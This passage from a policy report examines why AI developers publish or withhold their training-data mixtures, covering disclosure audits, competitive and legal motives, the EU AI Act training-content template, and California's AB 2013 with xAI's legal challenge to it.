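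## Why developers publish or withhold their mixtures

Copyright can prevent a developer from publishing its training text, but not a table of its sources and sampling weights. Few developers publish such a table, and OpenAI and Meta, which once did, have stopped. Developers mostly cite competition and security as reasons for withholding it. Fear of lawsuits probably matters too, although they seldom mention it.

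### What developers disclose

The most detailed record for pretraining is the October 2026 audit by Islam and Zaman, in which fully open releases scored 16.07 out of 24 and open-weight releases scored 5.19. The table covers nine of the 24 criteria and shows how many releases in each group met each one.

| Criterion | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
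| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| How each processing step works | 6 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Languages and their shares | 2 | 0 |
| Names of the largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Subject areas and their shares | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| A named outsider with access to the data | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight developers usually say how much data they used but rarely what it was. More than half of the points they scored came from three criteria: the size of the data, the stages of training and the objective of each stage. The first LLaMA, with its table of seven sources, was the only open-weight release that met the criterion for naming public datasets.

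None of the 24 criteria directly concerns sampling weights. The closest calls for the shares of subject areas such as news, shopping sites and code. LLaMA's table did not meet it, presumably because a line such as "Common Crawl, 67%" does not show which subjects the data covers.

Later releases do not reliably disclose more than earlier ones. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the next in the same family. The disclosure score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

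| Family | Scores out of 24, from earliest to latest release |
|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Falcon (first models, 2, Mamba, H1) | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| DeepSeek (LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash) | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Phi (1.5, 3, 4, 4-mini) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen (1, 2, 2.5, 3) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| OLMo (1, 2, 3) | 15, 17, 17 |

Llama's score partly recovered, but Meta disclosed less about its data sources in each successive report. The Llama 2 report replaced the table of named sources with a general reference to publicly available ones. The Llama 3.1 report explains in some detail how Meta filtered and deduplicated its data, which restored the three points for processing. But it gives only four broad categories of data, and the points for data acquisition fell from 2 to 1 to 0 over the three reports.

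### What a zero means

A zero in this audit means that the documents did not meet the whole criterion. It does not show that a developer hid something or that the information is unavailable. For example, anyone can download Olmo 3's training data, but it scored zero for outside access because the criterion requires a named third party. No fully open release earned the point for languages either, although a reader with the files could count the languages.

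Partial information also scores zero. Meta published the shares of Llama 3.1's four data categories, but Islam and Zaman judged them too broad to show which subjects the data covers. Meta also measured how far the training data overlapped with several important tests, but got no credit because the criterion applies to every reported test. A later release gets no credit for an earlier report unless its developer says the earlier description still applies.

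A developer can also earn a point by stating that it did not use a kind of data, so a score can overstate how much data the developer described. On the four criteria about licensed data and data from users of the developer's products, fully open releases averaged 3.9 points and open-weight releases 0.2, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the groups. The fully open projects probably had little of either kind to describe.

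The scores also depend on judgement. ChatGPT proposed them, and both authors checked each one against the documents, but the second to check could see the first's decisions.

Islam and Zaman took their criteria from a broader index of company practices. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria, from training data to the monitoring of finished products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The companies met 31% of the criteria on how they acquired data and 15% of those on what the data contained. Without IBM, which met all the criteria in both groups, the figures would be 25% and 8%.

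Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five criteria on the data's contents. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek met only the criterion on size. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index team, identifies IBM as the only company that described its data well enough for others to replicate it.

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change in what companies were willing to publish. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 criteria and left nine unchanged, and the four companies they added all scored in the bottom half. The share of invited companies that agreed to fill in a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index team had to use public documents to write reports for the other companies it scored, and these reports scored about half as high as the ones companies wrote themselves.

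Some of the decline is still real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025. On a criterion that had not changed, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from reporting a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens to giving no figure.

### The mixture as a competitive asset

Most developers that explain why they withhold their mixtures cite competition. OpenAI published GPT-3's data sources and their mixture weights in 2020, but in 2023 it described GPT-4's data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources", as *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of security research that uses language models, points out. In a 2023 interview reposted on downes.ca, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said, "My view of this is that training data is technology." He added that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

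More recent statements are similar. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information for 27 of their 100 criteria was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". xAI, the developer of Grok, made the fullest version of the argument when it sued to block a California law that requires summaries of training data. Its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the required disclosure as a "roadmap" for rivals.

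The argument rests on three premises:

1. Good data and good proportions make a better model, and they are expensive to find.
2. Rivals do not already have them.
3. A published description would let rivals catch up cheaply.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Experiments show that sampling weights affect a model's quality, and preparing data can cost more than training on it. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

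The second premise is false for most sources, though true for some. Nearly every developer starts with Common Crawl, Wikipedia and public code. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged in its own complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". In March 2026 the judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not identified anything distinctive about its own data or methods. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an advocacy group's guide to the case, reports that the judge refused to suspend the California law and that xAI has appealed.

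xAI could answer that it can't identify its secrets in public without losing them, and its motion does point to a more specific worry. It says that developers look for good data "particularly from sources their competitors are not using". A rival that learned the name of such a source could collect it too. This is a good reason to withhold the names of unusual sources, but a poor one for withholding a list that begins with Wikipedia.

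The third premise is weakest for the percentages, since those that suit one team's data and length of run often suit another's badly. *The Recipe for Success* (2024), from the data company Snowflake, reports that the team that built its Arctic model started from the published table for a rival's model, LLaMA, because most other reports said only that the data came from "various web sources".

The team then tried DoReMi, the method that adjusts mixture weights while a small model trains. Even from a neutral start, DoReMi arrived at a mixture similar to LLaMA's, but with more Wikipedia and less scientific text. That mixture did not improve the test results. Web text made up about 70% of the first phase of Arctic's training, against 82% of LLaMA's. Code started at 4.5%, the same share as in LLaMA's mixture. In later phases, the team raised code and scientific text to about a quarter of the mixture.

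LLaMA's table therefore saved Snowflake some work at the beginning but had little influence on its later decisions. Snowflake still had to test its own datasets, and it changed the mixture between phases based on the results. A rival probably learns more from the source names, the filters and the number of repeats than from the proportions.

Google makes a subtler argument, which is that harmless facts become revealing in combination. It told Wan and colleagues that the amount of computing, the number of parameters and a summary of the training data could together help competitors work out its approach. Part of this is simple arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

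$$C \approx 6\,N\,T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \approx \frac{C}{6N}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of training tokens. Meta reported a pretraining budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. This gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. With code at 17% of the mixture, Meta would have used about 2.7 trillion tokens of code. Anyone who also knew the size of Meta's code collection could calculate how many times training repeated it.

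The calculation supports Google's claim, although it gives only a rough outline of the training run, far short of a recipe. Others want the same numbers for public purposes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a dataset's size gives a rough idea of the computing used to train a model, and so of the model's environmental impact.

That paper also uses competition as an argument for disclosure. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, whose skill in mathematics and code outsiders could not trace to particular data. Companies are also starting to sign exclusive data deals. Better information about these deals and about the data behind a model's skills could help new companies enter the market. This argument is consistent with xAI's claim that disclosure helps rivals, but it treats that help as a benefit to everyone else. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company's lead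 deserves protection, and the usual defence of trade secrets is that companies would invest less without them.

Open-weight developers could reasonably argue that the parameters let a rival use the current model, while the data would help it build the next one. This distinction explains why many developers publish their parameters and keep their mixtures private, even though it seems odd to withhold data from rivals who can already download the finished model.

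### Fear of lawsuits

When a developer names its data sources, authors and publishers can see whose work it used, and some may sue. The law is unsettled, and a lawsuit can be very expensive, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement showed. Withholding the sources makes it harder for anyone to bring a case.

None of the developers quoted above gives legal liability as a reason. When the interviewer asked Sutskever whether it had influenced OpenAI's decision, he answered that training data was technology. Wan and colleagues infer the motive from copyright cases against several developers, which give all of them a reason to say less. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed.

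Fear of lawsuits explains why developers withhold their mixtures much better than it justifies the practice. If a developer used works unlawfully, secrecy protects it from the people it harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of evidence on AI risks, accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they share about their data, but warns that secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A developer that believes training is fair use has a better reason for secrecy, because even a successful legal defence takes years and a great deal of money.

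Secrecy also protects a developer only until a lawsuit begins. Anthropic had to hand over a spreadsheet of its mixtures during the authors' lawsuit, at least temporarily. But authors need some reason to think that a developer used their books before they can sue, so secrecy probably prevents some lawsuits.

Wan and colleagues object that legal risk can't explain the differences between companies, since IBM is subject to the same laws and published everything they asked for. They conclude that much depends on each company's choices. But companies can face different risks under the same laws. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others trained on "pirated data", and a company with fewer doubtful sources has less to fear from naming them. Openness is therefore weak evidence that a developer's data is clean, and withholding is even weaker evidence that it isn't, because developers have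 many other reasons to withhold.

Percentages alone rarely identify anyone's work, but they can still prompt awkward questions. Suppose a developer reported that books supplied 4.5% of a run of 15 trillion tokens, or 675 billion tokens. The three collections of public-domain books in Comma's data hold about 26 billion tokens, so a run would have to repeat them about 26 times to supply that many. Most readers would conclude that the developer had many other books and would ask where they came from. A developer can avoid the question by reporting a single share for "general knowledge" instead.

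### Contracts with data suppliers

Some developers pay for data, and the contract may forbid them to name the supplier or describe the terms. A developer bound by such a contract can't publish that part of its mixture without risking a lawsuit and the loss of the data.

A contract that prevents disclosure is a good reason to withhold details of licensed data, but it doesn't cover other data or prevent a developer from saying that the contract exists. The index team generally gives a company credit if it explains clearly that a contract prevents disclosure. Few companies seem to have done so. OpenAI, which reportedly licenses news from the Associated Press, met one of the 12 criteria on data acquisition, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none. IBM was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed data.

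In practice, developers can sometimes also name a supplier. The developers of Soofi S were not allowed to redistribute the Genios newspaper archive, but they published its name, number of articles and share of the mixture.

Suppliers may have their own reasons for secrecy. A publisher that sold its archive cheaply to one company would not want the next buyer to know the price. But developers and suppliers negotiate confidentiality terms, and a developer that wanted to describe its data could ask to name the source without disclosing the price. Too little is public about these contracts to say how often suppliers would refuse.

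### Attackers and personal data

Google gives a security reason for withholding information about its training data. If attackers knew which sources a developer used, they could plant text there to influence the next model, a technique known as data poisoning.

The risk of data poisoning depends on developers reusing the same sources, which they usually do. Publishing the mixture weights would also help attackers by showing which sources are repeated in training. LLaMA's training repeated Wikipedia but left out about a third of the code, so an attacker able to target either would have preferred Wikipedia.

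But attackers can already guess that a developer uses Wikipedia, GitHub and the public web, where strangers can most easily add text. Disclosure would help attackers most with small, unusual sources, which the developer could leave unnamed. Publishing data also helps defenders, because outsiders can search it for planted text. For example, outsiders found the test questions in Soofi S's published data soon after its release, although those were there by mistake.

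Companies that cite security concerns do not always withhold information because of them. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google describe how they protect their models from theft, which might seem a more sensitive subject. The index team asks only for general measures and finds that companies can disclose these with little or no loss of security.

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold the text itself. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, which are easier to find and copy in a published corpus. A list of datasets and their mixture weights contains no such information.

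Keeping a corpus secret protects the people whose details are in it from other readers, but it also stops them from learning that their details are there. In July 2026 a group of AI researchers and two advocacy organisations filed a brief with the court hearing xAI's appeal. They argued that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, test questions and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Developers could safely publish some facts about privacy, such as whether the data includes conversations with their own chatbots. Only two of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion on users' data.

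### The cost of documentation

Good documentation takes staff time away from other work. One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy to write a report. Companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions, and some got two extra weeks. Effort also affects the scores. The average rose by almost 10 points after companies saw their draft scores and sent corrections.

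Some kinds of information take much more effort to publish than others. Finding the licence of every work in a corpus is a large job, as the work on Comma showed. But a developer already has the sampling weights, since the training program can't run without them, and the names of the sources are usually in the same file. Publishing these would take little work beyond explaining the units and any changes during the run.

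Islam and Zaman suggest another way to save effort. For each release, a developer could say which parts of its earlier documentation still apply and describe only what has changed. This would not help a company that never documented its data.

### Why some developers publish

Developers of fully open models most often cite scientific use as their reason for publishing, which is why they release whole corpora as well as descriptions. One such use is checking whether test questions leaked into the training data, and *Chasing Shadows* describes how that problem spreads. Researchers often start from an existing model and train it further on their own examples, which they keep separate from their test set. If the original model was trained on text from the same websites, that text may have included the test set. A table of sources would show researchers the risk, but they would need the text itself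 to confirm or rule out a leak.

Publishing a mixture also brings influence. Together AI and Snowflake both started from LLaMA's mixture because it was one of the few available. This influence may help a developer gain a reputation, recruits and compatible tools, but its commercial value is uncertain. Meta dropped the mixture table from its next report, so being copied was evidently not enough to persuade it to keep publishing.

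Customers are another reason to publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points for describing their data, computing and methods as companies that sell to both businesses and consumers or only to consumers. They suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know more about the model's data. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the 13 companies sold mainly to businesses, and one of these, Amazon, met none of the criteria on the contents of its data. One company that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that serves other businesses.

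A developer's decision to publish may depend as much on what it sells as on who buys it. Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from a chipmaker, has the highest score in Islam and Zaman's audit, 18. Nvidia, which releases much of its data, also sells chips. Such companies can gain when others train more models, so they lose less by publishing a recipe. This fits the argument from competition, since developers who withhold the most tend to be those whose main product is the model.

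Public funding probably also encourages disclosure. Apertus and Soofi S come from publicly supported research programmes, and Ai2 is a nonprofit. These groups have less reason to protect a lead over rivals, and they have to justify their spending to people who want the results to be widely useful. But public support doesn't remove the other obstacles, as the Genios contract shows.

Finally, some developers publish because the law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries under California's law without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, takes this as a sign that a company can comply without revealing its trade secrets, if the state accepts such general summaries.

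### How much a partial release would answer

The arguments for withholding are stronger for some kinds of information than for others. The table compares three levels of detail, from a few percentages to the text itself.

| Reason for withholding | Shares of broad categories | Named sources with weights | List of works, or the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Weak | Strong for unusual sources, weak for common ones | Strong |
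| Lawsuits | Weak, unless a category such as books raises questions | Strong for doubtful sources | Strong |
| Supplier contracts | Very weak | Covers some suppliers' names | Strong for licensed data |
| Data poisoning | Very weak | Moderate for small sources, weak for well-known ones | Moderate |
| Personal data | None | None | Strong |
| Cost | Very low | Low | High |

None of the arguments for withholding mixtures is a strong reason to withhold the percentages alone, but they are also the least useful thing to publish. Most of the objections to publishing don't apply to Llama 3.1's four shares because those percentages reveal so little.

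A partial release could achieve the most in the middle column. A developer could list its well-known sources with their weights, units, snapshots and numbers of repeats, and combine the rest in a single line, such as "licensed and undisclosed sources, 9%". That line would keep an unusual source or a supplier's name private while showing readers how much of the mixture was missing. Soofi S comes close to this by stating the share of the one source that other teams can't download.

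A partial release would not satisfy a developer whose legal risk comes from common sources. Listing "Books3, 3%" would invite the same lawsuits as a full description, and hiding it in the undisclosed remainder would leave authors no better off. Partial release therefore addresses concerns about competition and contracts much better than the fear of lawsuits.

A developer can also show its data to an independent examiner without publishing it. This would protect trade secrets and personal details while still letting the examiner check for personal data or test questions. IBM was the only company in the 2025 index to give outsiders such access. Examiners can confirm or correct what a developer says about its mixture, but they can't give another team what it would need to train on the same mixture.

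## What legally required training-data summaries reveal

The European Union and California both require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. Neither law requires developers to disclose sampling weights, so they can comply fully without revealing their mixtures. The summaries could still include a fair amount about sources, but most large developers have written vague ones.

### The EU template

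Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever places it on the EU market, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Open source models are not exempt. Providers must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A summary covers every stage of training together, so readers can't always tell which data a provider used for pretraining.

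| Part of the template | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The model, its release date, the types of media and content, a size range for each type of media, the languages, and the latest date of data collection |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rights holders, only that such licences exist and the type of media. For other private datasets, the names if they are publicly known and otherwise a description |
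| 2.3 Scraped web data | The crawlers, their behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the domains that supplied the most content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on its users' data, and from which products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books |
| 3. Processing | How the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

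The size ranges are broad. For text, a provider chooses among less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-3's sources held about 500 billion tokens and Olmo 3's pretraining sources held 9.3 trillion, both in the middle range. The reported size describes the data after processing and before training, so it doesn't count repeats during training.

A provider that ran its own crawler must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped a million domains would list 100,000, and a small one would list 1,000. Neither has to say how much text came from each domain. The rule also doesn't cover Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset. A reader who knew which snapshots the provider used could look up their domains, but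 would not know which pages survived the provider's filters.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of public data of the same media type. The threshold is based on the dataset's size, not on how often it is repeated in training. If Meta had filled in the template for LLaMA, counting each of the seven sources as one public dataset, only Common Crawl, C4 and GitHub code would have passed 3%. Wikipedia, the books, arXiv and Stack Exchange each made up between 2.0% and 2.6% of the unique tokens, and a smaller share by size on disk. Meta could have covered all four with a general description, although they supplied 13.5% of the tokens drawn in training. The books included Books3, the pirated collection that authors would most want to know about.

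The third part of the template also leaves out most data processing. Providers describe how they handled opt-outs and illegal content, but the Commission doesn't require them to describe filters meant to improve a model's abilities, such as deduplication and quality classifiers.

The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 for models that were already on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, could enforce them from August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

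### Different mixtures, nearly identical summaries

In paragraph 22 of the notice, the Commission says that providers need not reveal "the exact mix and composition" of their sources. It wanted to keep providers' data curation and training methods confidential. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed".

This can hide large differences between training mixtures. For example, two companies could download the same two public datasets, one with 5 trillion tokens of web text and the other with 500 billion tokens of code. Each could then train a model on 6 trillion tokens, with code making up 5% of the tokens for one model and 60% for the other.

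| | Model with 5% code | Model with 60% code |
|---|---|---|
| Code tokens drawn | 300 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| Passes through the code | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Web tokens drawn | 5.7 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Passes through the web text | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| Size range in the summary | 1 billion to 10 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets in the summary | Web text and code | Web text and code |

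The second model trained on twelve times as much code and would probably be much better at programming, but the two summaries could match almost word for word, apart from the names and dates. The one other likely difference is in how they describe partial use of public datasets, because a provider that trained on only part of one must describe its general approach to choosing that part. The first company left out some of the code and the second left out some of the web text, but both could probably satisfy this rule by writing "a random sample".

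A provider may use the template's optional comments to give the size and weight of each dataset, but a company that considers its mixture a trade secret has no reason to do so.

### How good the summaries are

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the most systematic check of these summaries. It breaks the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight on the important ones, and a second evaluator reviews the scores. The results produce a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

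*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that a January 2026 search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and only five in all, mostly from small, open projects. It suggests that large companies were taking advantage of the year before enforcement began. Later counts fit that explanation. The number had risen to 39 by August 7, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

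By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the project's website, listed 80 summaries. The team had graded 64 of them and was still evaluating the other 16. These are some of the grades:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, a French company | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
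| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got more than a C+ on either measure. Part of the gap between these companies and the small projects comes from the template, because a developer that trained only on public datasets can answer "no" to the questions about scraping, licences and users, and the evaluators leave out checks that don't apply. This is presumably why Apertus and SmolLM3 scored 100% for transparency on private, scraped and user data in the January assessment. Bria AI's image model got an A for usefulness although it was trained entirely on licensed data, about which the template requires very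 little.

A summary can also get a good grade without revealing the mixture, because the evaluators follow the template, which has no field for sampling weights. The evaluators can't check a summary against the training data either, because they don't have it.

The low grades still reflect real omissions. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab reported several:

- No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list.
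- Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used.
- Some summaries contained wording too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content.
- Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed significantly.
- Several summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

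The missing list of snapshots matters most to anyone trying to rebuild a corpus. The list would take one line, and leaving it out protects very little because Common Crawl's archive is public.

The team found no summary for another 46 models that it thinks need one. Four are IBM's Granite models, which is surprising because IBM scored best on training data in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can therefore be open about its data and still not publish the required form, or publish it where the team did not look. The count is preliminary because one summary may cover several models if their training content is the same. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.6 Luna also covers GPT-5.6 Sol.

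Some summaries meet the legal requirements without describing any pretraining data, because a company that modifies another company's model has to describe only the data it added. Bielik, a Polish model, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so its summary can leave out most of the text used to train it. If the original model was on the market before August 2025, its own summary may not appear until 2027.

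The AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied, according to the project's website, which cites reporting by Euractiv. The investigation could lead providers to publish longer lists of domains and clearer dates, but it can't lead them to disclose sampling weights unless the Commission revises the template, which it has said it may do as it gains experience.

### California's AB 2013

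California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have made available to Californians since January 2022, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the twelve things that the summary must cover:

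1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the purpose of the system
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
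9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can answer about half of these with little more than "yes". The law doesn't define "high-level" or "data point", and the state has issued no guidance on how much detail is enough. If one developer counted documents as data points and another counted tokens, their totals for the same corpus would differ about a thousandfold.

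OpenAI posted a short summary that touches on all twelve items, and Anthropic posted a longer one that answers them in order. Both list broad groups, such as public internet data, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, without naming any datasets. OpenAI says its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright", which is true of almost any web corpus. The two summaries are no more informative about sampling weights than the European ones.

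| Needed to rebuild a mixture | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of sources | Large public datasets and the main scraped domains | Sources or owners, at a high level |
| Snapshots and dates | Links to datasets and collection periods | Collection periods |
| Extraction, filters and deduplication | Only measures on opt-outs and illegal content | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |
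| Size | One of three ranges for all text | Number of data points, in ranges |
| Sampling weights and repeats | Not required | Not required |
| Packing and random seed | Not required | Not required |

### xAI's challenge

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has asked the courts to block AB 2013. It has also posted a summary of its own, which names groups of data about as broad as OpenAI's, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

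xAI's trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI considers the names, sizes and purposes of its datasets to be such property and calls the law a "per se" taking, meaning a court need not weigh public benefit against private loss to find it unconstitutional.

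xAI argues that the law compels speech by making the company talk about how it builds its models. It wants the court to apply the strictest First Amendment test, which requires such a law to serve a compelling public interest and be closely fitted to that interest.

xAI also says that the law is too vague to follow. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives the company's example. A developer can't tell whether "the Internet" is an adequate description of a source, or whether it has to name specific collections such as the Library of Congress.

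xAI's argument that the law is vague weakens its argument about trade secrets. If "the Internet" is a sufficient answer, xAI can comply without revealing any secrets. Its claim of a taking is stronger if the law requires it to name specific sources. xAI can reply that it should not have to guess which reading is correct. The general summaries from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that, for now, developers are assuming a general answer is enough.

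California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that the law requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech. The state also says that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret the company would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the state, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

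On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continues. In reasoning quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he found no sign in the law of a plan to censor models because of their data, and he considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary, and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, also finds part of the speech argument weak. xAI compares the law to rules that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices on a controversial subject, but AB 2013 covers the sources and technical features of data and does not require developers to report on bias.

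The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions could return to the lower court whatever the outcome.

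The ruling could still affect more than training-data laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear for disclosure laws across the country, even if xAI loses. A court could uphold AB 2013 and still set a test that other laws would fail. The state also faces a tradeoff, because the less detail it says the law requires, the easier the law is to defend but the less anyone learns from the summaries.

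### Why a summary may not achieve its purpose

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* groups the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps. The first is between what lawmakers want and what they require developers to publish. A description of the data is enough to learn whether a model was trained on any personal information. But people who want to know whether their own name or book was in the data need an answer to a specific query, which neither law guarantees. Judging how well the data represents a population takes a large random sample or the full dataset.

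The second gap is in enforcement, because AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. In Europe, the maximum fine is at least €15 million. Private citizens can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. A developer who fears a copyright lawsuit may therefore find it cheaper to publish too little than to name its sources.

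Enforcers also have trouble checking whether a summary is true. US food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, had the same problem even though laboratories can test food. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to test than food, because an outsider may be able to show that a model was trained on an undeclared source but has no practical way to confirm that a list is complete.

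The third gap is that publishing information may not change what companies do. If courts continue to treat training on copyrighted books as fair use, an author who finds their book in a summary may have no legal claim. Ordinary users rarely read such documents. Business customers and researchers are more likely to use them, but they need more detail than the summaries contain.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would leave out the decisions that shaped it. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's crawlers prioritise pages, though research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Developers also write their documentation afterwards and present the work as an orderly sequence of steps, so readers can't see which choices the team disputed or made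 by accident.

Orr's objection also applies to sampling weights, since a table of weights doesn't include the reasons for them. For example, readers know why Comma's developers repeated small sources six times only because the developers explained it. But Orr's conclusion that more detailed disclosure may not help accountability seems too strong for weights. Weights result from developers' decisions, and a reader who knows that a developer repeated one source six times and used a quarter of another can at least ask why.

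### Listing every work

Other critics worry that lawmakers will ask for too much. AB 412, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and to tell owners who ask whether their works are included. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that no developer could do this because there is no complete register of copyrighted works to check the data against. It also warned that the cost would favour the largest companies.

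This is a strong objection to a full list. Copyright begins when someone writes a text, so it covers nearly every recent web page, and most pages don't name an owner. Ettinger and colleagues ended up with 9.7 billion web documents for Olmo 3, which would take a person about 300 years to go through at one second each.

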